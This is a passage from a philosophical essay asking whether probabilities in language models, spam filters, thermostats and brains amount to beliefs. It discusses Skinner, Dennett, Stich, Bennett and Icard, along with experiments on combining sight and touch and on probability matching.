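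new p(yes) = p(yes)^(1/T) / (p(yes)^(1/T) + p(no)^(1/T))

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities at 0.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no". At 0.5 the program squares them, giving 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to about 0.94 and 0.06. At 2 it takes their square roots, which rescale to about 0.67 and 0.33. The original odds of "yes" against "no" are 4 to 1. They rise to 16 to 1 at the lower temperature and fall to 2 to 1 at the higher one.

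| Temperature | "Yes" | "No" | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 16 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2 to 1 |

The weather report and the network's weights are the same in each row, and only the sampling temperature differs. If belief is the probability of a response, then the model has become surer of rain at 0.5 and less sure at 2 without any new evidence about the weather, a conclusion few people would accept.

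A Skinnerian need not say it either. Skinner added "other things being equal" to his definition, and the temperature could be one of those other things, like tiredness or drink in a human speaker. The Skinnerian would then have to specify the temperature at which the output probability counts as the belief. One could argue for 1, because developers normally compute the training penalty from the unaltered probabilities, so the model's learning history took place at that setting. This is a good behaviourist reason, since it refers to history and not to anything mental. It becomes less convincing if developers train the model further at one temperature and sell it at another.

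Alternatively, the Skinnerian could look for something that stays the same when the temperature changes, such as the difference between the network's scores for "yes" and "no". This difference is about 1.39 in all three rows, and the temperature determines what probabilities the program derives from it. Skinner defined the strength of a response as its probability, which does change with the temperature, so this difference is not strength in his sense. It is a number inside the program that helps to cause the answers, which is the kind of inner state he hoped to leave out of his explanations. It also need not be a credence in rain, because so far it is only a fact about the words "yes" and "no".

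Reinforcement would affect the answers differently. Suppose that developers reward the model for answering "yes" to such questions until the probability of "yes" is 0.94 at a temperature of 1. The original model gives the same probability at a temperature of 0.5, so that figure alone can't distinguish the two. At a temperature of 2, however, the retrained model would answer "yes" with a probability of 0.8, and the original with a probability of 0.67. Retraining gave the model a new tendency, whereas lowering the temperature only changed how the original model's existing tendency was expressed. Skinner's theory can describe this difference as long as it refers to the whole range of responses under different conditions, rather than to one probability.

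So a careful Skinnerian should say that the temperature has changed the probability of an answer but not the learned tendency. This is sensible, but it abandons the idea that any change in the probability of a response is a change in belief. It also doesn't show that the learned tendency concerns rain, since the rewards in the second case could have taught the model to say "yes" whatever the weather report said. Ramsey's approach would require an observer to vary what is at stake, for example by having the model choose between umbrellas and nuisances, and to check whether a single credence in rain fits all the choices. The temperature would complicate that test too, because a model that sometimes picks between two options at random will not always choose the better one.

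## Belief as what makes behaviour predictable: Dennett

Ramsey's observer works out which beliefs and desires would explain a person's choices, whereas Dennett's observer starts with the beliefs and desires a system ought to have and predicts what it will do. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He deliberately leaves open whether the system really has them.

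### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett's main example is a person playing chess against a computer and trying to guess its next move. The player could take what Dennett calls the physical stance, starting with the actual state of the machine's parts and using the laws of nature to trace the electrical energy through the circuits until the machine printed a move. This would work in principle, but the machine has far too many parts for anyone to do it. People take the physical stance towards a computer mainly when it breaks down, as when they predict that "it won't answer because it isn't plugged in".

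The design stance ignores the materials and relies on what each part is for. A player who has the program can predict the computer's move by following the program's instructions, provided that nothing breaks. Similarly, a typist knows that a bell will ring as the carriage approaches the margin, without knowing what the bell is made of. The smallest parts in such a description may be transistors or whole routines that generate and test moves.

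By 1971, according to Dennett, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which the player asks what the best move would be, given the computer's goals, the rules, and the information it has. If the player has left a rook undefended and the computer's bishop can safely take it, the player can predict the capture without knowing anything about the program.

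Dennett admits that such predictions are precarious. There may be no single best move, or the player may not be good enough to find it. The computer may also have information that the player has overlooked, such as the fact that the player cannot see four moves ahead. A flaw in the program can also make the prediction wrong, because the intentional stance assumes a good design. If a bug makes the program miss long bishop moves, it will not capture the rook. A player who notices the bug can allow for it, but is then relying partly on the design stance.

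Dennett thinks that doubts about whether the computer *really* has beliefs do not matter here. The player could call them "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and would still predict the same moves. David Chalmers's later term "quasi-belief" similarly leaves open whether the beliefs are genuine. But Dennett does require that the computer's stored information guide its choice of move. Someone who owns an encyclopedia in a language he cannot read possesses its information in a sense, but that information cannot guide what he does.

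The assumption that the system is rational also needs support. For the chess computer, the support comes from its programmers' skill, and for animals, Dennett appeals to natural selection. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict which way it will go without knowing about its training. The appeal to natural selection also gives Dennett an answer to the problem Chisholm and Geach raised, that a person's behaviour reveals his beliefs only to someone who already knows his desires. The reverse is also true, so Dennett accepts that any single case is circular. But he thinks observers can escape the circle in the long run, because evolved creatures mostly have true beliefs about what matters to them and mostly want what they need.

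These predictions reveal little about how a system works. Dennett is confident that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He would predict the same of any Martians who could hold a conversation. The prediction depends on arithmetic and on the assumption that those he asks can answer correctly and want to. If it comes true, it doesn't support any particular theory of how brains multiply.

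### Stockbrokers and striped dots

If the choice of stance is a matter of convenience, beliefs may seem to be only convenient fictions, and Dennett sometimes came close to saying so. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a criticism first published in 1981, Stich (2011) quotes him describing beliefs as "idealized fictions" that help people predict and explain actions. Two of Dennett's later papers, *True Believers* (1981) and *Real Patterns* (1991), make a stronger claim for beliefs.

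According to *True Believers*, a system has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably across a wide range of cases, and whether it does so is an objective matter. Dennett imagines Martians who know enough physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he telephones an order for shares. If they don't know that he is ordering shares, Dennett thinks they miss something real, because they don't see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market.

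According to *Real Patterns*, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list. For example, a row of 900 dots might alternate between ten black and ten white, except that nine of the dots are the wrong colour. A complete list takes 900 bits, one yes-or-no entry for each dot. A shorter description states the rule and lists the nine exceptions. Ten bits are enough to give the position of each exception, so the exceptions take 90 bits. Even if the rule takes another 200, this description is about a third as long as the complete list. If a random half of the dots were the wrong colour, stating the rule would save nothing, and the row would contain no such pattern.

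Dennett thinks belief attributions are like the rule for the stripes. They leave out details and are sometimes wrong, but they sum up a huge range of behaviour in a few sentences. His view is a mild form of realism, because the stripes are there whether or not anyone notices them. Sometimes two different sets of beliefs may fit a creature's behaviour equally well, each with its own exceptions. When this happens, Dennett thinks there is no further fact about which beliefs the creature has. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agrees with him on this point.

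On this view, people can share a belief without sharing any particular inner state. Stich repeats Dennett's story of Jacques, who shoots a fellow Frenchman in Trafalgar Square. Sherlock arrests him, Tom reads about it in *The Times*, and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, but they learned it so differently that Dennett doubts they share any one inner state. Stich also doubts it, but he thinks that when we say two people have the same belief, we may mean only that their inner states are similar enough for the purposes of the conversation. He therefore does not conclude that beliefs are abstract.

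### Why the baby looks cute

Dennett later added an account of what the brain does, which is where probabilities enter his theory. *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?* (Dennett, 2015) takes up David Hume's explanation of why people think they see causes. Hume thought that we don't see a ball cause a window to break, even though it seems to us that we do. In his account, we have often seen one kind of event follow another, so when the first happens we expect the second, and we mistake this expectation for something we can see in the world.

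Dennett believes that people make similar mistakes about many other properties. To explain these mistakes, he first asks what a system has to distinguish to do its job. The elevators in a skyscraper, for instance, have to respond differently to different floors and calls. A system's ontology, in Dennett's terms, is the list of things it has to deal with. An engineer may need this list to explain what the elevators do, but that does not mean the elevators are aware of anything on it. An animal's ontology consists mainly of what the psychologist James Gibson called affordances, the opportunities for action in its environment, such as things to eat and holes to hide in.

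According to Dennett, the brain deals with affordances by making Bayesian predictions. It expects a door to open, a cup to hold liquid, and a solid object to have a back that will come into view as the person walks round it. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he calls the brain an "expectation-generating organ" that produces new affordances as it goes along (quoted in Rucińska, 2020, *Affordances in Dennett's From Bacteria to Bach and Back*).

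People also need to predict themselves. Dennett gives the example of seeing a baby, whose facial proportions trigger urges to cuddle and protect it. An adult approaching the crib also expects to feel those urges. When they come as expected, there is no prediction error, and the brain treats this as confirmation that the baby has the property of cuteness. Dennett claims that finding the baby cute consists entirely in these expectations and their confirmation.

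A creature could respond to a baby's face by caring for the baby without expecting its own urge to do so, or having any other state about its own response. A scientist would still have to mention cuteness to explain what the creature did, so cuteness would be part of what Dennett calls its "elevator ontology". But the creature could not point cuteness out, think about it, or give it as a reason. To say "I picked her up because she's so cute", a person needs some grasp of how babies like this affect her, which she gets from expecting her own urges.

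Expecting one's own reactions probably isn't enough, since an autopilot could predict its own next correction without being able to tell anyone. Dennett's account of what people can report also depends on other people. He suggests that others need to know what is going on in our minds, so we have come to describe them in simple terms that others can understand. He contrasts this with the language of Rossel Island in the South Pacific, which has ninety distinct sounds and thousands of verb forms, and may have stayed so complicated because few outsiders had to learn it. David Baßler, commenting on the essay, objects that Dennett does not explain step by step how creatures came to monitor their own dispositions.

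Rucińska asks whether people or their brains deal with affordances. If an affordance is a relation between an animal and its environment, she doubts that a brain can create one by making predictions. Dennett (2020), in *Comment on “Affordances in Dennett’s From Bacteria to Bach and Back”*, replies that affordances are real properties which, like colours, cannot be defined without mentioning observers. He thinks asking where they are is as unhelpful as asking where your euros are. His reply does not settle whether the expectations involved belong to the person or the brain. Dennett says he created one affordance, the sound of his daughter's voice, and then adds "or rather my brain". The same doubt arose about Bayesian theories of vision, since a probability in someone's visual system need not be that person's credence.

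Expectations also do not determine what a person will do. Someone who expects a cup to hold liquid may drink from it, fill it or ignore it. Spurrett argues in *Affording Affordances* that a creature with several affordances needs some way to choose between them, and that a system of preferences is a good general solution. The two umbrella owners likewise had the same credence in rain but did different things.

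Dennett's evidence that the brain makes Bayesian predictions is fairly weak. He discusses a laboratory illusion called colour phi, in which a red disc appears briefly on the left, then a green one appears on the right, and people see a single disc that moves across and changes colour on the way. The brain had no information about the green disc until it appeared, so it must have filled in the change of colour afterwards. Dennett explains this as a Bayesian guess about what was most likely to have happened. But a brain with a fixed rule for joining up flashes could produce the same illusion without representing any probabilities, so the probabilities might belong only to Dennett's model of the brain.

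### Dogs have beliefs but no opinions

A dog may expect a walk when its owner picks up the lead, and expect it less strongly when it is raining, but it cannot hold that the sentence "Walks are good for dogs" is true. In his 1978 essay *How to Change Your Mind*, Dennett calls expectations like the dog's beliefs, and calls a commitment to the truth of a sentence an opinion. Beliefs in this sense guide behaviour and come in degrees, and animals have them. Opinions are all or nothing, and only a creature with language can have them. Dennett drew on the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who had described assenting to a sentence as a kind of bet on its truth.

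Dennett's "belief" is therefore close to credence, and his "opinion" is close to full belief, although most people would also say that a dog simply believes there is a cat in the tree. A person's beliefs and opinions may conflict, as when a nervous passenger sincerely says that flying is safe but grips the armrest throughout the flight. The distinction also helps with the lottery problem, because someone can have a very high credence that his ticket will lose without holding the opinion that it will.

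Dennett's 1971 paper describes what such a commitment involves. If someone makes an assertion, other people can ask for evidence that it is true, and for evidence in his behaviour that he believes it. When his assertions contradict one another, observers must either take his word for what he believes and attribute irrational beliefs to him, or insist that he is rational and reject some of what he says. Dennett doubts that neuroscience could settle this. A scientist who could predict from someone's brain which sentences he would accept might have found his beliefs, or only what Dennett calls "assent-inducers".

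A simple Bayesian learner could have beliefs in Dennett's sense, if attributing them helped people predict its behaviour. It could not have opinions, because it adjusts its estimates by degrees and has no sentences to commit itself to. Graham's filter classifies messages as spam, but it can't defend a classification or withdraw one because it conflicts with another. A language model can produce the sentences that opinions require and offer a defence of them when asked. It's harder to say whether it is committed to any of them, since it may produce the defence in the same way as the original sentence, and then act in ways that fit neither.

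### McCarthy's thermostat

The thermostat is the simplest machine that people seriously discuss as a possible believer. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, attributed three beliefs to it: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. He thought people could understand a thermostat without attributing beliefs to it, and that such attributions were most useful for machines we understand only partly. He used the thermostat as an example because it is easier to see what attributing a belief amounts to when we know how the machine works.

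John Searle replied in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not. A theory that implies thermostats have beliefs, he argued, contradicts the distinction it was supposed to explain. He added that real beliefs can be strong or weak, rational or superstitious, and that it is hard to see how those words could apply to a piece of metal on the wall.

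Dennett is closer to McCarthy, but in *True Believers* he explains why the thermostat seems a poor candidate for having beliefs. The same device could control something other than a room, so little about it makes its states concern a room's temperature. If engineers gradually added other sensors and more ways of heating the house, each addition would leave fewer other jobs the device could do, and it would become more natural to say that its states are about the house. Dennett does not think it would begin to have beliefs at any particular stage.

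Bennett thinks Dennett is too permissive. His "unity condition" is that we should explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when this brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One rule linking one kind of stimulus to one kind of movement covers everything it does, so there is no reason to attribute thoughts about food to it. Another animal might chase, dig or lie in wait, in response to many different sights and smells. The only thing these episodes have in common is that they are ways of getting food. Knowing this, we can make predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow", which we could not get from a rule about any one stimulus.

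Bennett allows for mistakes. An animal may snap at a bit of bark in the wind because it looks like a fly. We can still explain the snap by a belief about food, because the situation resembles others in which snapping would have caught food.

The thermostat fails the unity condition because one rule covers everything it does, that the switch closes whenever the temperature falls below 65 degrees. Dennett seems to accept something similar in a remark Bennett quotes, which says that "a much too simple mechanical explanation" counts against attributing beliefs. This would justify Searle's reaction to the thermostat, but not his view of machines in general. Searle would have denied that a computer had beliefs even if its behaviour was as varied as an animal's, since he held that running a program is never enough for having a mind.

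### Block's machine and the Martians' puppets

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that would pass any test of conversation but, in his view, have no intelligence at all. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within a certain time, such as an hour. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the current one so far and prints the next line. It therefore converses as intelligently as its programmers would.

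The intentional stance would work very well on this machine. If it had said that it grew up in Leeds, an observer could sensibly predict that it could name some towns in Yorkshire. The machine also seems to meet the standard of *Real Patterns*, because a description of its supposed beliefs would be far shorter than the table of conversations.

Dennett replies that nobody could build such a machine. If a conversation has twenty exchanges and a person could sensibly type any of a thousand things each time, the machine would need replies for 1,000^20, or 10^60, different conversations. The Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. Anything that could converse this well would need a more efficient way to produce its answers. Bennett quotes Dennett's claim that an intentional system of any interest must have "a great deal of structural and processing complexity". This is a good reason to treat fluent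 conversation as evidence of complex processing. But Block's objection was that two machines could behave in the same way although only one of them could think, and it does not matter to that objection that one of the machines is too big to build.

Stich makes a similar objection. Dennett had conceded that we might stop regarding some "people" as believers if we discovered that they were puppets controlled remotely by Martians. Stich points out that, under Dennett's theory, this discovery should make no difference, because the puppets' behaviour is as predictable as ever. The puppets and Block's machine both show real patterns, but the beliefs of the Martians and the programmers produce those patterns. If we deny that the puppets and the machine have beliefs for this reason, we must think that the source of a pattern matters as well as the pattern itself. The same worry might apply to a language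 model, because it is trained on what people have written. But a language model can also answer questions that do not appear in its training text, so it is not just a table of other people's replies.

### Predicting people who make mistakes

The assumption of rationality causes a different problem for Dennett. A perfectly rational believer would never contradict itself and would believe everything that followed from its beliefs. Stich describes an engineer called Oscar, whose job is to stop dangerous operations at a factory. One day there is an explosion. Oscar's data logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would have recognized as a warning, but nobody could have known that the data implied it until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. Oscar has a good excuse because he did not believe the equation, but an ideal believer would have believed it.

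Dennett claims that when people do something unexpected, we first suppose that they know or want something different from what we had thought, and only later question their rationality. Stich replies with the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little in change. Stich assumes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to cheat him.

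According to Stich, Dennett wavers between two answers. One is to insist that belief requires rationality and that we have to use the design stance to predict lapses. Dennett compares this to a group of poor chess players who make an average of three illegal moves per game without ever noticing, and who are not thereby playing a different game that allows three illegal moves. The other is to start from an ideally rational believer and then adjust the predictions for what we know about people's limitations. Stich prefers this, and it seems to describe how we would predict the behaviour of the boy, who wants to give the right change but may slip in the subtraction.

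Stich also rejects the argument that natural selection makes creatures rational. An animal that falls ill after eating one kind of berry may be better off avoiding everything that looks similar. Many of its beliefs about what is poisonous will then be false, but they will do it very little harm if there is plenty of other food.

On Stich's own account, when we say that someone believes something, we mean that he is in an inner state similar to the one that would lead us to say the same thing ourselves. This explains why we can easily say what people believe when they make familiar mistakes, but struggle when their reasoning is very strange. Similarly, if a learning machine draws very different inferences from ours, no sentence may accurately describe what it believes. And since Stich takes beliefs to be inner states that cause behaviour, on his view a machine without suitable states has no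 beliefs, however well we can predict its behaviour. He accepts that people could also turn out to lack such states, and therefore beliefs.

### Does a spam filter need beliefs?

One could say that the imaginary filter in the earlier example believes fairly firmly that the "prize" message is junk, but leaves it in the inbox because it is anxious not to lose legitimate messages. This is a reasonable explanation after the fact. To *predict* what the filter would do, an observer would need to know how firm the belief was and how anxious the filter was. The posterior of 0.93 and the cut-off of 0.95 provide this information, and anyone who has them can predict the result without mentioning beliefs.

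The intentional description sometimes makes worse predictions. If someone shuffled the words in a genuine letter, a reader who wanted to find real letters would notice that it no longer made sense, but Graham's filter would give it the same probability as before because it considers words separately. Or suppose that a message seems to come from the tax office, so that losing it could be a disaster. Someone who cared about lost letters would want more evidence before deleting it. The filter's designer did care about lost letters, but the filter applies the same cut-off whatever is at stake.

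The intentional description might still be useful to a spammer who has never seen the program. If his messages about prizes stop getting through, he may decide that the filter has "caught on" and start writing "pr1ze" instead. He may also expect it to catch on to the new spelling after enough users complain. This prediction is sensible and would hold for many filters with quite different programs. But he could make the same prediction by saying that words common in mail that users reject will soon count against a message.

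Beliefs would be more useful for predicting a mail program that could protect an inbox in many ways. It might look up one sender, ask the user about another, and hold a third message until it could check an invoice against earlier ones. "It will find some way to check whether the invoice is genuine" could be a good prediction even for an engineer who had its code, since the engineer might have to run the program to find out which method it would use. Such a program would also come much closer to meeting Bennett's condition.

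We can compare the two descriptions of a thermostat or a spam filter without an experiment because we can write down the rule it follows. Nobody can write down such a rule for a large neural network. Philosophers can say what would make an attribution of belief useful, but researchers have to measure whether it predicts the network's behaviour better than a simpler description does. Even a successful prediction will not reveal how the network works. Dennett imagines two robots, Ruth and Sally, that act like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely match Mary's, while Sally's program produces the same actions by a different method. From the intentional stance, all three have the same beliefs. Stich explains that Sally's different method may show in her response times and errors, so an investigator would have to measure these or look inside to tell her from Ruth.

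## Experiments on people: does the brain hold probabilities?

People have beliefs, but it doesn't follow that their brains hold probabilities. Some of the best-known evidence that they do comes from experiments like the one in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (2002), in which Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether the brain combines estimates from sight and touch as Bayes' rule recommends. For example, someone who picks up a matchbox can judge its size by looking at it and by feeling it between finger and thumb. The two estimates usually differ a little, but the person perceives one box of one size.

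### Combining sight and touch

Ernst and Banks asked people to judge the height of a computer-generated ridge. Participants saw the ridge and felt it through devices that pushed back against a finger and thumb, so the experimenters could make it look slightly taller or shorter than it felt. They could also add noise to the picture, which made sight less reliable.

Ernst and Banks first tested sight and touch separately. Participants compared pairs of ridges, and the more often they confused ridges of nearly the same height, the more variable their estimates must have been. Ernst and Banks used these results to calculate how people ought to combine the two senses. They then had participants compare a ridge that looked one height and felt another with ordinary ridges, which looked as tall as they felt. If a participant found the conflicting ridge as tall as an ordinary ridge of 51 mm, then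 51 mm was the combined estimate.

Suppose that sight gives an estimate of 50 mm with a variance of 1, and touch gives 56 mm with a variance of 4. The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean, so touch is the less reliable sense here. If the errors of the two senses are independent and follow bell curves, and no height is more likely than another beforehand, Bayes' rule says to weight each estimate by 1 divided by its variance:

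estimate = (50/1 + 56/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 64 / 1.25 = 51.2 mm

variance = 1 / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8

The combined estimate is closer to what sight suggests, and it is more reliable than either sense alone. If the experimenters make the picture noisier and leave touch as it was, the best estimate moves towards touch:

| Variance of sight | Weight given to sight | Best estimate | Variance of best estimate |
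|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 51.2 mm | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 53.0 mm | 2.0 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 54.8 mm | 3.2 |

The participants behaved very much as the calculation predicted. They relied mainly on sight when the picture was clear and mainly on touch when it was noisy, and they could tell ridges apart more finely with both senses than with either one alone.

The improvement in precision rules out the simpler explanation that people use only one sense at a time. Someone who chose sight on 80% of occasions and touch on the other 20% would also give an average estimate of 51.2 mm. But their answers would jump between about 50 and 56 mm, and the variance would be 7.36 instead of 0.8. So the participants were combining the estimates, and the weights they used depended on how reliable each sense was.

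### Can springs do the same job?

A mechanical device could also produce the estimate of 51.2 mm. Suppose two springs pull a pointer along a ruler, one towards 50 mm and the other towards 56 mm. If the first spring is four times as stiff as the second, the pointer comes to rest at 51.2 mm. A theorist could describe the device as a Bayesian estimator, but the probabilities would be only modelling probabilities, like those an analyst might read into Graham's rule about the word "click".

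If the picture became noisier, the springs would give the wrong answer unless something loosened the first one. Something in the brain has to make the corresponding adjustment. If an internal state varies with the reliability of sight and determines how much weight sight receives, it passes the test for a represented probability, at least in a modest form. A sceptic could reply that the state might respond only to how scattered the picture looks. The brain could follow a rule such as "the more scatter, the more weight on touch" without representing how likely any height is.

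One way to choose between these explanations is to test whether the same state affects other tasks. People tend to see shaded shapes as if light came from overhead, which Bayesian theorists explain by a prior. Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst reported in 2004 that experience could change this prior. After participants touched shapes whose shading fitted light from a different direction, they interpreted shading differently, and the change carried over to a different visual task. A stored expectation about where light comes from, used in both tasks, explains this much more easily than a rule that merely links one kind of picture to one kind of answer.

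Recordings from nerve cells can provide more direct evidence. In *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, the philosopher Thomas Icard describes an experiment that Tianming Yang and Michael Shadlen published in 2007. Monkeys saw a series of shapes and then looked left or right for a reward. Each shape was evidence for one side or the other. If one shape favours left by 2 to 1, the next favours left by 5 to 1, and a third favours right by 2 to 1, multiplying the odds gives 5 to 1 in favour of left, a probability of about 0.83. Multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so a cell could track the evidence by raising or lowering its firing rate after each shape. Yang and Shadlen found cells whose firing rates followed the logarithm of the combined odds. These rates also predicted where the monkey would look.

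This is good evidence that something in the monkey's brain varies with the probability. The recordings alone do not show that the choice depended on the recorded cells, since those cells might have reflected a calculation that other cells had made and acted on. Even if changing the recorded cells' firing changed the monkey's choices, the result would apply to a choice between two options after a lot of training, which is very different from a person's belief that Macy's is uptown.

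### Realists, agnostics and a false choice

*Bayesian Models of the Mind* (Rescorla, 2025) says Bayesian cognitive science postulates that certain mental processes conform, at least approximately, to Bayesian norms. Rescorla is a realist about the field's successful models, which requires only that the brain's processes actually approximate Bayesian inference. The experiment with light fits this view. A realist can say that the training changed a prior, which then affected what people saw. An instrumentalist can predict the same result but cannot explain why a calculation about a stored expectation predicts it so well.

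Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, recommend agnosticism. They agree that the brain has to cope with noisy and ambiguous information, but deny that this makes Bayesian models the best account of how it does so. Psychologists seldom compare the Bayesian theory with other formal theories of uncertainty. One of these allows a person to have a range of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.7, instead of a single number. Another ranks possibilities by how surprising they would be. Bayesian methods may be popular partly because statistics and machine learning have already supplied the tools.

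In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, one urn contains fifty red balls and fifty black ones, and another contains a hundred red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red from the first urn than on red from the second, and the same goes for black. If they had a single credence for each color in the second urn, these preferences would put both credences below one half, but the two must add up to 1. A range of probabilities can explain both preferences if people judge each bet by the lowest probability of winning in that range.

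The urns show that people do not always choose as Bayesian theory requires. They are much weaker evidence about how people combine sight and touch, and Rescorla claims only that *certain* mental processes are Bayesian. Colombo and colleagues also mention a perceptual case, the illusion that the smaller of two equally heavy objects is heavier. Some psychologists have called it "anti-Bayesian" because people expect smaller things to be lighter, which should make the small object feel lighter than it is. Megan Peters, Wei Ji Ma and Ladan Shams replied in a 2016 paper that the illusion is "not anti-Bayesian after all".

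Such replies are part of what worries the critics. A theorist who may choose the prior, the likelihood and the costs of error after seeing the data can make a Bayesian model fit almost anything. Colombo and colleagues make the point with Bayes' rule itself. Let h be the prior probability that a Bayesian theory of the mind is true, and suppose that the theory implies some experimental result. Let α be the probability of getting the same result if the theory is false. Then the probability of the theory given the result is

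h / (h + α(1 − h))

If h is 0.4 and rival theories would probably have predicted the result too, so that α is 0.8, the probability rises only to about 0.45. If α is 0.1, it rises to 0.87. Ten independent results, each with an α of 0.8, would together raise the probability to about 0.86. But Colombo and colleagues doubt that the successes of Bayesian models are independent, and point out that a theory usually implies a result only with further assumptions.

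This argument is weaker against some experiments than others. Ernst and Banks measured the reliability of each sense before they tested the two together, so they could not adjust those measurements to fit the combined results. Many rival accounts, including the one on which people use one sense at a time, would not have fit those results. But the argument still applies in part, because a brain that weighted the senses in the same way without representing probabilities would have produced the same results.

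Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, distinguish "black-box" Bayesian models, which describe only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, from mechanistic ones, which describe the processes in between. They say philosophers tend to assume that anyone who offers a black-box model is an instrumentalist and anyone who offers a mechanistic model is a realist. They argue that both kinds of model can be given either a realist or an instrumentalist interpretation.

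A black-box realist could hold that the weighting formula truly explains how people's judgments of the ridge depend on noise, whatever the brain does to produce them. A mechanistic instrumentalist could describe nerve cells as storing variances because this description suggests useful experiments, without believing that they store any. Williams and Drayson compare idealized Bayesian reasoners with the ideal gases and frictionless planes of physics, which many realists accept in genuine explanations. They also repeat Ma's point that a brain could perform Bayesian inference without neurons that encode probabilities.

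This distinction is helpful, but it makes realism less informative about belief. Dennett might be satisfied with a true account of the pattern in people's judgments, but a representationalist needs to know what happens between the input and the judgment. A realist about a black-box model may have nothing to say about that.

Cognitive scientists seem undecided. In 2026, researchers used three large language models to rate 6,941 sentences about Bayesian models from 211 articles, after checking how well the ratings agreed with an expert's. Averaged within each article, the ratings leaned towards instrumentalism in 160 articles, leaned towards realism in 39, and were mixed in 12. Articles on perception and movement were more realist than those on higher-level thought. Only about a third of the variation in the ratings was between articles, so a single article often contained both realist and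 instrumentalist language.

These figures measure how scientists write, so they are not evidence about whether brains hold probabilities. They may also overstate how many of the writers are instrumentalists. Under the rating scheme, realism was the view that a Bayesian model describes the mind's actual mechanism, and instrumentalism was the opposite view. If Williams and Drayson are right, a scientist could describe only inputs and outputs and still be a realist.

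### A tendency to imagine rain

Even a realist has to explain how a brain could hold so many probabilities. Icard gives the example of guessing what is in a room. If the room may or may not contain each of five things (a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink), there are 32 possible combinations. With forty things, there are over a trillion. People can easily say whether a room with a sink is likely to have a stove, but they cannot have stored an answer to every question of this kind.

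His solution is that the brain stores a model that can produce examples. He illustrates it with a small network that has a switch for each of the five things. The switches turn on and off at random, but the connections between them make some combinations more likely than others. When the stove's switch is on, for instance, the sink's is more likely to turn on. To learn about rooms with a stove and a sink, one holds those two switches on, lets the others run for a while, and looks at the result. In Icard's network, the chair's switch is on in 24% of such results. If one holds the window and lamp switches on instead, it is on in 81%. The network stores neither percentage, but one can estimate both, and many others, using only its five switches and the connections between them.

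Icard proposes that many of a person's credences are tendencies of this kind. On this view, having a credence of 0.3 in rain means having an internal model that would produce rain in about 30% of its samples. He argues that such a tendency can do what a credence should do, because it reflects how things look to the person, can respond to evidence, and combines with desires to guide action.

Like Skinner, Icard identifies a belief with the probability of an event, but for Icard the event happens inside the head. He says he is replacing Ramsey's propensity to act with a propensity to sample. His proposal blurs the distinction between output and represented probabilities in one way. The chance that the internal model produces a sample of rain is an output probability of that model. That chance can also be a represented probability of the whole system, because the rest of the system uses the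 samples to decide what to do.

The two umbrella owners show how this differs from Skinner's account. Suppose each draws ten samples, or imagined days, and it rains on three of them. The first owner loses 5 units each time she gets wet and the second loses 2, so over the ten days, leaving the umbrella at home means a total loss of 15 for her and 6 for him. Carrying it means a total loss of 10 for either of them. She therefore takes it and he does not, as before.

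If each of them draws only one sample, however, the difference disappears. When the sample is rain, both would rather carry the umbrella than get wet, and when it is dry, both would rather have their hands free. Both will therefore carry an umbrella on 30% of such days, and the probability of the action will equal the credence. Skinner's claim then gives the right number for someone who wants to avoid the rain and decides after imagining a single outcome, but not for people who imagine a few more before deciding.

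### Guessing 70% of the time

In a typical psychology experiment on probability matching, one of two lights comes on in 70% of trials and the other in 30%, and people guess which will be next. The best policy is to choose the more common light every time, which is right 70% of the time. Groups of people often choose it on only about 70% of trials, matching how often it comes on. They are then right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

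Icard explains the behaviour by supposing that people draw a few samples from an internal model and give the most common result. With one sample, they choose the more common light 70% of the time. Two samples give the same rate if people break ties at random. With three, they choose that light whenever it appears at least twice, which happens about 78% of the time. With five, the figure is about 84%. Edward Vul and colleagues reviewed several decades of these experiments and, according to Icard, found that people behaved as if they had taken more samples when the stakes were higher.

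Alternatively, people may have precise probabilities and add some randomness when they choose, much as a text generator does when it draws from its probabilities at a given temperature. The usual formula for this in psychology has the same form as the one for temperature, and it fits probability matching just as well. Icard prefers sampling because it spares the brain from calculating the probabilities exactly, which it would have to do first if it followed the formula literally. This is a reasonable argument about how much the brain has to compute, but we could not tell from the choices alone which process had produced them.

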